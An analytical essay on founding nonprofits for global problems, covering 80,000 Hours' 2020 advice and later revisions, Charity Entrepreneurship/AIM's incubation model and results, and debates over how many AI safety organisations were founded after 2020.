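# Founding new nonprofits to work on pressing global problems: the 2020 advice from 80,000 Hours and what followed

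## What 80,000 Hours recommended in 2020, and why

Nonprofit entrepreneurship means starting and building an organisation to benefit society rather than make a profit. It is one of several ways to work on a large problem such as pandemics, extreme poverty or the risks of advanced AI. A person can also join an existing organisation, or take a well-paid job and donate. People often compare these options by their counterfactual impact, which is the difference an action makes compared with what would have happened without it. A founder whose charity vaccinates ten thousand children has little counterfactual impact if another charity would have reached the same children a month later.

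80,000 Hours is a careers charity named after the rough length of a working life. Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill founded it in July 2011, according to *80,000 Hours*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. It is part of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good they can and then do it. The charity publishes research on careers and advises people one to one. In its early years it strongly emphasised earning to give (choosing a job for the money one can donate), and from about 2015 it turned towards direct work in research, advocacy and policy. More recently it has focused mostly on helping people work on AI.

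### The August 2020 list

In August 2020, 80,000 Hours published *Ideas for high-impact careers beyond our priority paths*, a list of fourteen options for people who want to improve the long-term future. The charity's priority paths were the careers it recommended most highly and had investigated in some depth. *These are the world's highest impact career paths according to our research* had set out the original ten, which included AI safety research, AI policy, grantmaking and work on biological risks. Founding an organisation was not among them, although two of the ten, working at effective altruist organisations and managing operations, involved joining one.

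80,000 Hours compiled the 2020 list quickly and described its method openly. Staff asked six advisers which paths people, including 80,000 Hours itself, undervalued. They gave more weight to any path suggested twice, then spent a little time on each idea. The list records what a few well-informed people thought worth considering further, and 80,000 Hours did not present it as a ranking or a study of outcomes.

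80,000 Hours thought nonprofit entrepreneurship had great potential, but left it out of the priority paths because it was unusually risky and so not something to recommend widely. Other careers with great potential were left out because they had room for few people. Some, such as policy work beyond AI and biosecurity, might have become priority paths, but nobody had written them up yet. Information security looked as promising as the priority paths for many people, but staff had not looked into it enough to be sure. Research management seemed less valuable than the priority paths for someone equally good at both, though it was still a top option for some people.

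### The argument for founding and the warnings

80,000 Hours wrote in the entry that starting an organisation can be "extremely valuable" if it addresses a key bottleneck in a pressing problem area and either nobody has tried the approach or no effective organisation covers it. A bottleneck here is whatever most holds back progress on the problem. Both conditions concern counterfactual impact, because a new organisation adds little if it works on something that isn't a bottleneck or does work that a competent organisation would have done anyway.

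80,000 Hours warned that most new organisations struggle and that a nonprofit can often be harder to build than a company. It also warned that a new organisation tends to draw resources away from existing ones, so a founder can set a field back more easily than it seems. The new organisation's staff, donors and experienced advisers might all have been useful elsewhere, and that loss occurs even if the organisation does decent work.

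The third warning is that one of the first organisations in an area may put others off the issue, especially if it makes poor progress. A donor who sees the only charity in a field fail may conclude that the problem is hopeless, even if the team was at fault. 80,000 Hours weighed this risk against the greater information value of exploring a new area. A failed first attempt can show later founders what not to try, if somebody records what happened.

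80,000 Hours therefore advised that people should not generally start out aiming to found something. They should first learn about a pressing problem and take a job in the field, and consider a new organisation only if they find a gap that no existing organisation can fill. The staff wrote that organisations that grow out of a field's needs in this way "usually seem to be much more promising", but gave no failure rates or cases in support. If the pattern is real, it may be due more to the knowledge and contacts that founders gain from years in the field than to how they came by the idea.

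80,000 Hours ends the entry by acknowledging that general advice is hard to give because so much depends on a person's situation, and offers to talk to anyone who thinks they have found a gap. It also points readers to Charity Entrepreneurship, an incubator (a programme that helps people start organisations, often by supplying ideas, co-founders, training and first funding), especially if they are interested in global health or animal welfare. Those were not the main concerns of the list, which was about the long-term future. For that area, 80,000 Hours could offer an interview with Jade Leung, who was then surveying people interested in starting such projects.

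### A worked example

A small calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. It is a reconstruction of the reasoning and does not come from the article. Let *p* be the chance that the organisation succeeds, *V* the value of success, *D* the value lost elsewhere because the organisation took people and money, and *H* the harm that a failure does to the field. Then:

net value = *pV* − *D* − (1 − *p*)*H*

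Suppose success is worth 20 units, the diverted resources 2, and the harm of failure 1. With a one-in-five chance of success, the expected benefit is 4. Subtracting 2 for the diverted resources and 0.8 for the expected harm leaves a net gain of 1.2. With a one-in-ten chance, the expected benefit is 2, the diverted resources are still 2, and the expected harm is 0.9, which leaves a net loss of 0.9. Founding breaks even at a one-in-seven chance of success.

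The other terms matter as much as the odds. In each row below the first, one number differs from the base case:

| Situation | *p* | *V* | *D* | *H* | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| Weaker founder or weaker plan | 0.1 | 20 | 2 | 1 | −0.9 |
| Even odds that someone else would have filled the gap | 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| Founder gives up a more valuable job | 0.2 | 20 | 3.5 | 1 | −0.3 |
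| First organisation in a field, where failure does more harm | 0.2 | 20 | 2 | 5 | −2.0 |

Founder fit mainly affects *p*. The choice of idea also affects *p*, but its main effect is on *V*, because an idea that others would soon have carried out is worth less. The same venture can therefore be a good bet for one person and a bad one for another, and a very able founder with a second-rate idea may do better to take a job. But nobody can tell a 10% chance from a 20% chance by introspection, and here that difference determines whether founding is the better choice.

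The formula omits the value of information from a failed attempt. If the lessons were worth 1 unit whatever the outcome, even the one-in-ten venture would come out slightly above zero. The formula also leaves out the many organisations that neither succeed nor fail. A mediocre one that survives for ten years uses up people and money every year, which a single figure for *D* understates.

### How the advice changed

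An older 80,000 Hours page, *The entrepreneur*, argued that people have too little incentive to start organisations. New organisations innovate in ways that benefit everyone, so founders capture only part of the value they create. The high chance of failure also deters people who would found an organisation for status. On this reasoning, someone who cares about the social result should find good opportunities that others have neglected. The 2020 entry instead treats the risk of failure mainly as a reason for caution. The two positions are compatible, since too few people may found organisations even if most of those who consider it would do badly.

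Another early 80,000 Hours profile, *Founding effective nonprofits (international development)*, partly covers what founders themselves gain. It puts typical pay at $100,000 to $130,000 a year in nonprofits with budgets of several million dollars, and adds that founders make contacts and have the chance to turn their organisation into a model for others. The charity evaluator GiveWell, for example, had encouraged openness by being very open itself. By September 2025, 80,000 Hours kept this profile in a list of reviews it advised readers to take "with a pinch of salt".

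The larger change came in 2021, because of growth in funding. In *Is effective altruism growing?* Benjamin Todd estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to effective altruism, a sum that had grown by about 37% a year since 2015. They were giving away only about $420 million a year, just under 1% of that sum. There were about 2,600 committed members, and their number had grown by 10% to 20% a year between 2018 and 2020. Todd concluded that people who could find ways to spend large sums well had probably become scarcer relative to the money.

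80,000 Hours came to see a lack of founders as the key bottleneck in its top problem areas. In November 2021, according to its archive, it published a full career review, *Founder of new projects tackling top problems*, and added founding to its most recommended careers. In the example, plentiful money lowers *D* because a new charity no longer takes its budget from an old one. But it doesn't reduce the diversion of people, who were the scarcer resource on Todd's own figures.

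80,000 Hours has since given the path less prominence, though its core advice has hardly changed. The September 2023 version, *Founder of new projects tackling top problems* (Todd, 2023), summarises the case in the same words as the May 2026 text. By September 2025, founding was not among the eleven paths that 80,000 Hours ranked as the highest-impact it had identified. In mid-2026, 80,000 Hours' *Top career paths* listed it among more than twenty options under the review's new title, "Founding new organisations", with a note that an update was coming. Staff had marked six of those paths as key bottlenecks, including scaling existing organisations but not founding new ones.

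80,000 Hours explains that choice in *Scaling organisations making AI go well*. Experts it interviewed said that AI safety organisations badly needed people who could manage staff, build systems and reason about strategy. A summary of the same name for the Effective Altruism Forum adds that many of these organisations planned to grow fast on new philanthropic money and struggled to fill posts such as chief operating officer and chief of staff. Founders need largely the same skills, so a capable organiser who starts something new in this field may leave a senior post empty elsewhere. Such interviews tend to favour the needs of existing organisations, since people notice a vacancy more readily than an organisation that nobody has started.

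*AI safety undervalues founders* argues that 80,000 Hours gives researchers far more attention than founders, and that its founder review "feels like a stub". The review is a full-length article, but the criticism applies better to its evidence, since it gives no figures on how new nonprofits fare.

### Fit, timing and risk in the later review

The founder review, as it stood in May 2026, was based on what 80,000 Hours calls a medium-depth investigation. It opens with Moderna, whose founders set out in 2010 to make vaccines from RNA and which was ready when COVID-19 arrived. Moderna shows how large *V* can be, but it provides little evidence about *p* because it is a commercial company and was chosen after it had succeeded.

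To be a good fit, a founder needs an idea good enough that donors will prefer it to their other options. Others have usually taken the obvious ideas, so finding a good one requires some edge, such as expertise or unusual motivation. The motivation has to last the five to ten years that an organisation may need to get off the ground. Founders also need some ability to lead and a willingness to do many jobs just well enough. *Should you start a nonprofit or join one?*, a forum post, describes a founder's daily work as doing everything, including the tasks they are bad at, and raising the money for their own salary and everyone else's.

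80,000 Hours argues that judgement matters more in a nonprofit than in a business, because a nonprofit's leader can't use revenue to see that the work has gone wrong. This partly explains its 2020 remark, made without support, that nonprofits can be harder than companies. The charity's own markers of a good first two years are sound finances, no clear disasters and some success in attracting talent. An organisation could meet all of them without making any difference to the problem it works on.

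On when to found a nonprofit, 80,000 Hours cites a study by the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues of 2.7 million people who founded American companies between 2007 and 2014. Their average age at founding was 41.9, compared with 45.0 for founders of the fastest-growing 0.1% of companies. A founder aged 50 was 1.8 times as likely as one aged 30 to achieve the highest growth. 80,000 Hours expects the same of projects that aim to do good, but this extrapolates from company growth to social benefit. It also thinks people can often gain the specialist knowledge and contacts needed for AI safety or biosecurity within about a year if they make meeting people in the field their top priority.

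80,000 Hours advised founders to start with one very small version of the idea, perhaps alongside a job, and to design it to settle a key uncertainty. A worked example shows why this can help. Suppose a founder thinks the true chance of success is equally likely to be 20% or 10%. Going ahead without a trial is worth 0.15 units on average. A trial that costs 0.2 units and reveals the true chance lets the founder stop if it is 10%, which raises the average to 0.4. Real trials reveal much less than that, and 80,000 Hours warned that pilots usually look more cost-effective than the full programme.

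The next step after a trial is seed funding, the first substantial money a new organisation receives, before it has a record of results. 80,000 Hours names several sources, including the Long-Term Future Fund and, for bigger projects, Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of 80,000 Hours.

The treatment of risk has shifted since 2020. The earlier entry focused on harm to the field. The later review still tells founders to limit the downsides, and it lists some they tend to forget, such as losing the good their staff would have done in other jobs. But it gives more space to reassuring founders that people often overestimate how much failure would hurt them personally, since most can return to ordinary employment and many people will respect the attempt. That is a fair answer to someone worried about their career, but it doesn't address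 *D* or *H*, which fall on other people.

80,000 Hours has also become less strict about working in a field before founding a nonprofit in it, though it still normally recommends doing so. It notes the common view in business that founders can't care enough about an idea someone else gave them, but thinks this is somewhat less true of nonprofits, an assumption that incubators such as Charity Entrepreneurship depend on. It suggests that people who are free to do so might take three to twelve months to learn about and test ideas, including other people's.

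## Charity Entrepreneurship: choosing the idea first, then the founders

Charity Entrepreneurship gives most of its founders an idea chosen by its researchers. It recruits people who want to start a charity, including some who have never worked in the field, and offers them a short list of interventions (specific ways of tackling a problem, such as text-message reminders about vaccinations). The organisation has operated as Ambitious Impact (AIM) since February 2024, but still uses the older name for its incubation programme.

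The method grew out of two earlier charities. In 2016 Joey and Katherine Savoie started Charity Science Health, which sent vaccine reminders to people in India. Joey Savoie then advised Brendan Eappen, a pre-medical student, to found a charity. Eappen and Nikita Patel started Fortify Health, which works with Indian mills to add iron and folic acid to flour. Charity Entrepreneurship says both ideas came from quick reviews of about 45 interventions. Both charities later received grants from GiveWell. Savoie and Karolina Sarek set up Charity Entrepreneurship to repeat the process with more founders.

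AIM sometimes dates its incubation work from 2018, but the first programme ran in 2019. Charity Entrepreneurship described the 2019 round at the time as its first formal two-month programme, and its *Presenting 2021 incubated charities* counts 2021 as the third year. The 2018 date probably refers to the start of the organisation.

### From a long list to a launch

Researchers begin with a long list of ideas and cut it in stages, doing just enough work at each stage to discard the weaker ones. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's audited trustees' report for the year to March 2025, researchers cut about 240 ideas to four in a round on global health, and founders turned all four into charities. In a round on farmed animals, researchers cut about 130 ideas to three, but founders took up only one. AIM offered the other two again to the cohort of February 2026.

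Staff choose 10 to 20 participants for each programme from thousands of applications. The first round was smaller: 145 people applied, 17 received offers and 13 took part. The application had five stages (a written form, two interviews and two test tasks) and took about 13 hours to complete in full. Charity Entrepreneurship told applicants that they needed neither relevant professional experience nor strong expertise in their preferred cause, but 71% of those it accepted rated their familiarity with that cause as high or very high, and nobody who rated it as low or none got in. Interview scores correlated with acceptance at about 0.59. Staff used those scores to decide whom to accept, so the correlation can't show that interviews identify people who will run good charities.

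The training lasts two months and takes place mostly online. Participants do small projects together, such as comparing interventions or estimating what a programme would achieve per dollar, which lets them try out several possible co-founders before choosing one. Towards the end they write a proposal for their chosen idea and ask for a specific sum. Programme staff comment on the draft, then send it to the Seed Network, a group of about thirty individual donors who fund early-stage projects. A new charity can receive up to $200,000. Partner organisations in the United States can hold the money until the charity is legally registered.

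Seed grants have grown. The five charities of 2021 were offered $537,000 in total, an average of about $107,000. The four in Charity Entrepreneurship's *Announcing four new charities!* (2025) secured $696,000, an average of $174,000.

### Where good ideas come from

Charity Entrepreneurship argues that most people start a charity because a cause has moved them, and few compare the options first. In business, competitors soon take an obvious opportunity, but Savoie thinks charities face much less competition on impact, which leaves "lots of fairly easy wins" for anyone who looks systematically. First Embrace, one of the charities launched in December 2025, sets up hospital wards for kangaroo care, in which a mother holds a small newborn against her skin. More than 20 randomised trials had already tested such care, but AIM's researchers judged there was still room for a new charity to spread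 it.

In 2020, 80,000 Hours advised people to work in a field before founding a nonprofit in it. This advice assumes that published studies leave out much of what a founder needs to know, such as which officials will cooperate or what others have quietly tried and dropped. Its weakness is that people who have spent six years on malaria will mostly notice gaps in malaria work, and may never learn that the same effort would do more against lead poisoning.

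Charity Entrepreneurship assumes that a wide comparison finds better ideas than long immersion, and that strangers can carry out an idea they did not think of. The founders it recruits risk discovering local obstacles only after they have launched. A mistake in the research also passes to everyone who builds on it, and the research team shrank to three full-time employees in the year to March 2025. The method favours already tested interventions, so it suits vaccine reminders better than AI safety.

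Charity Entrepreneurship's view of what matters most has shifted. After the first cohort, it wrote that choosing a promising intervention was the most important part of starting a successful charity. Later, in *Tips for people considering starting new incubators*, it wrote that founders were consistently the strongest predictor in its data of how well a charity would do. These claims can both be true, because all of its founders choose from a list that researchers have already screened. The ideas therefore differ less than they do among charities in general, and differences between founders account for more of the results.

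### The record and who assessed it

Charity Entrepreneurship reported that by autumn 2025 its programme had launched more than 50 charities, which had raised over $68 million, and that it had paid out $3.6 million in seed grants. The money the charities raised is good evidence that experienced donors think well of them. It is weaker evidence of counterfactual impact, because backers such as GiveWell and Open Philanthropy would probably have given much of it to other effective charities.

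Counts of people reached are less informative. AIM gave both 75 million and "35+ million" in the same 2025 announcement, and its trustees gave 47 million for the period to March 2025. Some of these people heard a radio message and others received medical treatment. A reader who works in Uganda objected to such totals in 2023, pointing out that $10,000 of radio time there could reach a million people with any message. Charity Entrepreneurship largely agreed and said that many of its charities would need randomised trials before anyone could know their effect.

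Charity Entrepreneurship's *After launch how are CE charities progressing* is the most detailed account of successes and failures. It dates from early 2023, when there were 23 charities. Staff estimated that 40% matched or exceeded the cost-effectiveness of the strongest charities in their fields. Another 40% were in a "steady state", which included every charity in its first year. The last 20% had closed or might close, so that figure is not a failure rate, though staff expected about one charity in five to shut down eventually.

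Several readers found these figures too good to believe. One, who would have expected a success rate nearer 5%, asked whether the measurement was circular, since an organisation that picks an idea for its high estimated impact and then carries it out will estimate that it is having a high impact. Savoie agreed that this was a concern and said the best remedy was assessment by outsiders such as GiveWell, who have no reason to favour his charities. He added that a charity spending $1 million a year could count as a success if it were twice as effective as GiveWell's best, whereas business investors would think a company of that size trivial.

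On Savoie's own test, the record is respectable but well short of 40%. By spring 2025, GiveWell had funded nine of the charities, almost a fifth of the total. That proportion somewhat understates their success, because GiveWell doesn't fund animal charities and many of the others were too new to have many results. But a GiveWell grant doesn't mean that GiveWell ranks a charity among its best.

A shortage of funding for the years after launch has limited the programme. Charity Entrepreneurship estimated that an average charity needs about $150,000 in its first year and $2 million over the next four, which is too much for most seed donors and too little for large institutions. In March 2025 AIM secured $500,000 a year for three years to help fill this gap. By that estimate, the money covers one charity at a time, although donor groups convened by AIM also contribute.

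AIM now describes strong founders as the scarcer resource, and it plans to launch about 20 charities a year. In an earlier analysis, it found that the best fifth of founders typically produced most of the impact, and it guessed that going from 30 trainees to 50 might raise total impact by only about 20%. The larger target therefore makes sense only if AIM finds more excellent applicants, and it has begun recruiting well beyond effective altruism to find them.

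### One charity's evidence: Kaya Guides

Kaya Guides was founded through the 2022 programme with a $110,000 seed grant. It treats depression among young adults in India through WhatsApp. Participants receive Hindi videos that teach self-help techniques, and a trained guide without clinical qualifications calls them for 15 minutes a week over five to eight weeks. The charity adapted the course from Step-by-Step, a World Health Organization (WHO) programme that had reduced depression in randomised trials.

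Kaya Guides tested its version on 103 people and measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. Only 25 people completed the final questionnaire. Their scores fell by 10 points on average, and 72% of them at least halved their score. The test had no control group of similar people who did not get the course. Kaya Guides told critics that a control group would have added logistics and time while much of the programme was still unsettled.

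The charity thought the results looked too good and asked for an outside review. Joel McGuire of the Happier Lives Institute, which studies wellbeing, estimated a moderate effect of 0.54 standard deviations. He called this a naive guess from general evidence about psychotherapy and said it was probably an upper bound. McGuire was independent of Kaya Guides, but his institute had itself come through Charity Entrepreneurship's 2019 programme.

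In 2025, Ambitious Impact published a collection of updates written by its charities. Kaya Guides reported that it had treated 1,145 people, at about $140 each. Their scores fell by five points on average, half the fall in the pilot. In 2024, 40% of participants at least halved their score and 25% recovered fully. The charity mentioned no control group.

| Result | Who produced it | Control group |
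|---|---|---|
| Step-by-Step: effect of 0.48 standard deviations | WHO trial | Yes |
| Pilot: average fall of 10 points among 25 people | Kaya Guides | No |
| Pilot: effect of 0.54, probably an upper bound | Joel McGuire, Happier Lives Institute | No; estimated from other studies |
| 1,145 people treated: average fall of 5 points | Kaya Guides | None mentioned |

Without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the five-point fall the course caused. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many improve within two months whatever they do. Those who feel better may also be more likely to fill in the last questionnaire.

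In the WHO programme's trial, 13.3% of the control group halved their scores after receiving only basic information and a referral. If Kaya's participants would have improved at the same rate without the course, it accounts for roughly 27 of the 40 percentage points, and each additional person who responds costs about $520. If 30% would have improved anyway, the cost is about $1,400.

On Kaya Guides' own figures, its course did about 0.7 times as much good per dollar as giving cash to poor people. The charity reported producing 6 WELLBYs per $1,000, where a WELLBY is one extra point of life satisfaction, on a ten-point scale, for one person for a year. It also equated its target of 45 WELLBYs with about five times the benefit of cash, which puts cash at about 9. It described its result as "0.7× more cost-effective" than cash, which makes the course sound better than cash when these figures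 show it was worse.

The team's forecasts had been far higher. In 2023 it thought it could reach 45 times the benefit of cash at scale. After the pilot it projected 20 times for 2025, counting only the immediate effect, at a cost of $31 per participant. It now aims to treat 15,000 people a year at $25 each by the end of 2026. The WHO trials are a good reason to think the treatment works, so the main uncertainty is whether Kaya Guides can deliver it at that cost without making it less effective. AIM is confident enough to want a second charity of the same kind, and its *Introducing our newest recommended ideas* lists guided self-help, informed by Kaya's approach, as an option for founders in the September 2026 cohort.

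### Companies, philanthropy and open problems

AIM also tried incubating companies through Founding to Give, a programme for people who pledged to give effective charities half of what they personally made from an exit, usually the sale of the company. In *AIM's Founding to Give Program*, Baas and T.K. (2026) reported that two cohorts had drawn over 3,000 applications and produced 38 founders and 24 companies. They also announced that AIM would not run a third. They concluded that the best versions of the idea would need a different model and different connections. One version would be an incubator for a single industry, such as healthcare in India, and another would be a much larger programme in San Francisco that launched hundreds of companies a year.

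Baas also shared survey answers about what founders would have done without the programme. The median founder put the chance of starting something within three years at roughly 65% to 75%, but founders said they would have donated only about 10% of an exit. If a founder makes £1 million, they would give £500,000 under the pledge, compared with an expected £70,000 without the programme (a 70% chance of founding, times 10% of the proceeds). The £430,000 gain would repay most of the two cohorts' direct costs, which Baas put at about £260,000 each. This assumes that the founder keeps the pledge and would have done equally well without the programme, and it leaves out any good the founder would have done in another job.

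The decision to stop was part of a return to nonprofits under Samantha Kagel, who succeeded Savoie as chief executive in December 2025. AIM had already scheduled an extra round for June and July 2026 to start about three to five organisations that improve philanthropy, for example by advising large donors or training grantmakers. AIM's *Want to start a Philanthropic Organization?* (2025) argues that funders set the incentives under which charities work, so better funders should lead to better charities. In 2024, a one-off programme launched five groups that raise money for effective charities, though AIM did not expect any of them to become a standout success.

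Ambitious Impact (AIM) relaxed its usual method for the philanthropy round, opening applications before it had a final list of ideas and inviting experienced people to propose their own. For the September 2026 cohort, by contrast, it accepted only applicants who did not already have an idea for a global health charity.

A round for animal charities, due to start in February 2027, departs further from the original approach. AIM says that animal welfare has far fewer well-tested interventions that nobody is already pursuing. Its researchers will therefore mostly recommend "frontier problems", such as the culling of day-old male chicks in Asia, and leave founders to work out how to solve them. AIM's model for this is Aaron Boddy, who had given shrimp little thought before he co-founded the Shrimp Welfare Project through the 2021 programme. After the usual two months of training, founders will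 get another three months of funding to meet people in the industry and test possible solutions before they ask for a seed grant.

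## How many AI safety organisations were founded after 2020, and whether that was enough

People founded at least 75 AI safety organisations between the start of 2021 and September 2025, and the true number is probably closer to 100. Both figures cover organisations, and teams inside larger ones, that work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI through research, policy or support for the field. Most founders had to find their own ideas and co-founders because AI safety incubators started late in the period.

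The figure of 75 comes from the tables in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post that lists organisations with their founding years and estimated staff. The list draws on searches with Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, and the staff numbers are guesses based on the organisations' websites, LinkedIn pages and publications. The post reports 70 technical organisations, which study AI systems themselves, and 49 non-technical ones, which work on policy, governance and advocacy. Of the technical organisations, 67 were still active, with the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff working on AI safety. The non-technical organisations had about 500. The same author's 2022 estimates were 300 for technical staff and 100 for non-technical staff.

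| Founding year | Technical | Non-technical | Total, each counted once | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 | 11 | Redwood Research, MATS |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 | 16 | Center for AI Safety, Epoch AI |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 | 16 | METR, Apollo Research |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 | 25 | Transluce, AI Futures Project |
| 2025, to September | 5 | 2 | 7 | LawZero, Geodesic |
| All | 53 | 26 | 75 | |

Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and the UK's AI Security Institute appear in both of the post's tables, so each counts once towards the total. The total also excludes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was founded in 2000 but has a second entry for 2024, when it turned from research to advocacy.

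In the tables, 33 organisations date from 2020 or earlier, so the field more than tripled in under five years. The newer organisations account for about 470 of the 604 active technical FTEs and 262 of the 489 non-technical ones. Most of the newer organisations are tiny. Of the 53 that are technical, 32 had five FTEs or fewer.

The post gives annual growth rates of 24% for technical organisations and about 30% for non-technical ones, but these cover 2010 to 2025 and are a poor guide to the years after 2020. The tables show 16 technical organisations in 2020 and 66 active ones in 2025, or growth of about 33% a year. Non-technical organisations went from 19 to 45, or about 19% a year. The post fits a straight line to the non-technical data, which implies a steady number of new organisations each year and therefore a falling percentage growth rate. Working backwards from the published rates also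 gives about 80 new organisations, but only because an underestimate of technical organisations offsets an overestimate of non-technical ones.

### What the count includes and misses

Many of the 75 are not the kind of venture 80,000 Hours had in mind in 2020. Eight are university research groups, ten are companies such as Anthropic and Goodfire, and four are government bodies. The list also includes a student group at Harvard, a team at Meta and one independent researcher. That leaves about 50, most of them nonprofits.

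The list also has large gaps. It omits BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, and Horizon, which places people in policy jobs, as well as five of the six AI security start-ups that *AI safety undervalues founders* names as launched in 2025. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing too. The 2025 row covers only part of the year, and a web search is likely to miss organisations that have just started.

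Ryan Kidd, who wrote *AI safety undervalues founders* and helps run the research training programme MATS, estimated that about 150 organisations were promoting AI safety in November 2025. The tables contain 108 different names. If the same proportion of Kidd's 150 date from after 2020 as of those in the tables, founders started about 100 after 2020. One reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought the shortfall could be larger, because its estimates for past years were consistently higher than the author's earlier ones. On that pattern, its count of people for 2025 might be 50% to 100% too low.

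Part of that upward revision came from a change in method. The 2022 model started each organisation at one person and increased its staff steadily. The 2025 model applies today's staff numbers to every year since the founding, so it gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year the company began. This overstates the field's size in its early years and understates how fast its staff grew, but it doesn't affect the number of foundings.

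The counts also contain smaller errors. The figure of 70 technical organisations probably still includes a duplicate entry for Apart Research. The author agreed to remove it, and the table now has 69 rows. The non-technical table has 45 rows, four fewer than the text reports. The staff figures are rougher than the founding years. The Center for Human-Compatible AI is listed with 10 FTEs, but one of its researchers estimated 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought perhaps a quarter of the 25 FTEs listed there worked on the risks of very advanced AI.

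Only one of the 75, a research group at New York University, is listed as closed. This is weak evidence of how often new organisations fail, because a search made in 2025 mostly finds those that still exist, and the non-technical table doesn't record closures at all. The count therefore can't be used to test the warning from 80,000 Hours that most new organisations struggle.

### Kidd's case for more founders

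Kidd thinks AI safety needs many more founders. He is a physicist who left academia and became co-executive director of MATS, according to BlueDot Stories' *Why AI Safety Needs Founders*. He declared an obvious conflict of interest as a founder, and said many of his claims had less support than he would like.

Kidd's main evidence is that applications to MATS were growing faster than what he called deployed research talent. Applications from would-be mentors were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and those from would-be fellows (the trainees) by 1.8, while deployed research talent was growing by only 1.25. The first version of *AI safety undervalues founders* had given a figure of 1.5 for mentor applications. Kidd concluded that training programmes and founders were the main constraints on the field.

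He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. Growth of 25% a year would make it only about six times larger in that time. A tenfold increase would require growth of 33% a year, and a hundredfold increase would require 78%.

The mismatch suggests that many people want to do this work and can't get in. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% in summer 2025. But applications can also rise because the same people apply to more programmes or more unsuitable people apply. Even if most applicants are good, existing organisations could hire them. The average active technical organisation in the tables has about nine full-time-equivalent staff. Employing 3,000 technical researchers would take about 330 organisations of that size, or the existing 66 if each grew to about 45.

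The post with the field count argues that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem, and a total of 3,000 is within that range. Its example is the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers. The comparison figures came from ChatGPT with web search. One reader replied that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. Another reader estimated that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than the 21% a year that the post gives for technical safety staff.

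Kidd also gave reasons why too few people become founders. Research roles bring more status, often better pay, and easier access to the offices where funders and advisers work. People who worry about AI catastrophes tend to be sceptical and cautious, traits he thinks are poorly suited to starting a company. Funders had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. About 10% of MATS alumni had nevertheless founded something. Kidd said he had done little to encourage this beyond giving a short talk in each programme and inviting interested people to chat.

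Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, agreed that the field undervalues work that multiplies other people's efforts, and said this makes it harder for MATS to hire. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind who mentors for MATS, thought that founders already had fairly high status, at least once their organisation had some momentum.

### Whether growth is the right aim

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, also wanted more people to start organisations, but he thought Kidd's arguments were weak. He said anyone who just wanted a bigger field could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or FAR AI, which can absorb plenty of talent. He thought much of this growth would be bad for the world, because it would strengthen the companies that create the risk. Kidd replied that a great founder would do more to expand safety research by starting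 a research organisation or training programme than by taking a job at one of those places.

Neither had evidence that could settle the matter. Another commenter argued that a new employee should be compared with the next-best candidate, whereas a founder's organisation might not exist without them. This is the strongest reason to think that founders have a large counterfactual impact. It was stronger in 2020, when the field had 33 organisations in total, than in 2024, when the field gained 25 and somebody else might soon have filled the same gap.

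*There should be more AI safety orgs*, an earlier post by someone who had just started one, argued for founding more organisations but conceded that under most normal circumstances it is much smarter to join an existing one, get mentorship and help it grow from within. That is close to the 2020 advice from 80,000 Hours, although the writer had a declared interest in the opposite conclusion.

Habryka also worried that rapid growth lowers quality, because it attracts many people who want money or status and learn to look like good candidates, which makes it harder for funders and employers to tell who is good. He thought the typical MATS participant had got weaker over the last few cohorts, and that half of them could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. Kidd rejected both claims and pointed to rising mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements. Someone who attended both the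 fourth and eighth programmes thought quality had slipped slightly, though the fourth had included more very weak participants.

Kidd's evidence was about technical skill, whereas Habryka mostly cared whether participants understood the risks and could judge which work mattered. Both could be right if MATS had become better at choosing engineers and worse at choosing future leaders. Habryka's measure probably matters more for founders, because they have to decide for themselves what their organisation should work on.

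### Who should found, and what

Habryka thought the best organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and built up their own understanding of the problem. Nanda generally recommended getting some experience in the field before founding an organisation, and could think of hardly any successful AI safety organisations without a highly experienced co-founder. One reader suggested Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, as a possible exception. Kidd replied that its chief operating officer had been highly experienced and had joined soon after it began, but another reader could find no earlier work on AI safety in the officer's employment history.

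Kidd himself had observed that many successful founders work in research-heavy roles. He thought this was largely because research has high status, so ambitious people go into it and few founders come from other backgrounds. His critics took this as evidence that founders need research expertise. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from a list of successful founders, because the list leaves out everyone who tried and failed.

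The practical disagreement is smaller than it appears. Kidd agreed that strong researchers should found research organisations. He thought people without research skills could start training programmes, advocacy groups and product companies, and learn much of the job by doing it. But the people he gave as examples of good training programme founders had earlier run student groups or worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism, so they too had relevant experience.

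Several readers doubted that more founders would mean more useful organisations. One argued that founders should look for problems everyone else has missed, and that nobody finds these by asking funders and incubators what they want. This reader didn't want a fifth company that evaluates AI models or a fourth that does interpretability (research into how models work internally). Kidd answered that there were only three or four decent-sized evaluation organisations, with a large and changing set of models to examine.

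The field count gives some support to both. Among technical organisations founded since 2020, it lists only three evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute) and ten interpretability groups, including a large team at Anthropic. A new founder in interpretability would therefore need a much clearer reason to think the work was missing.

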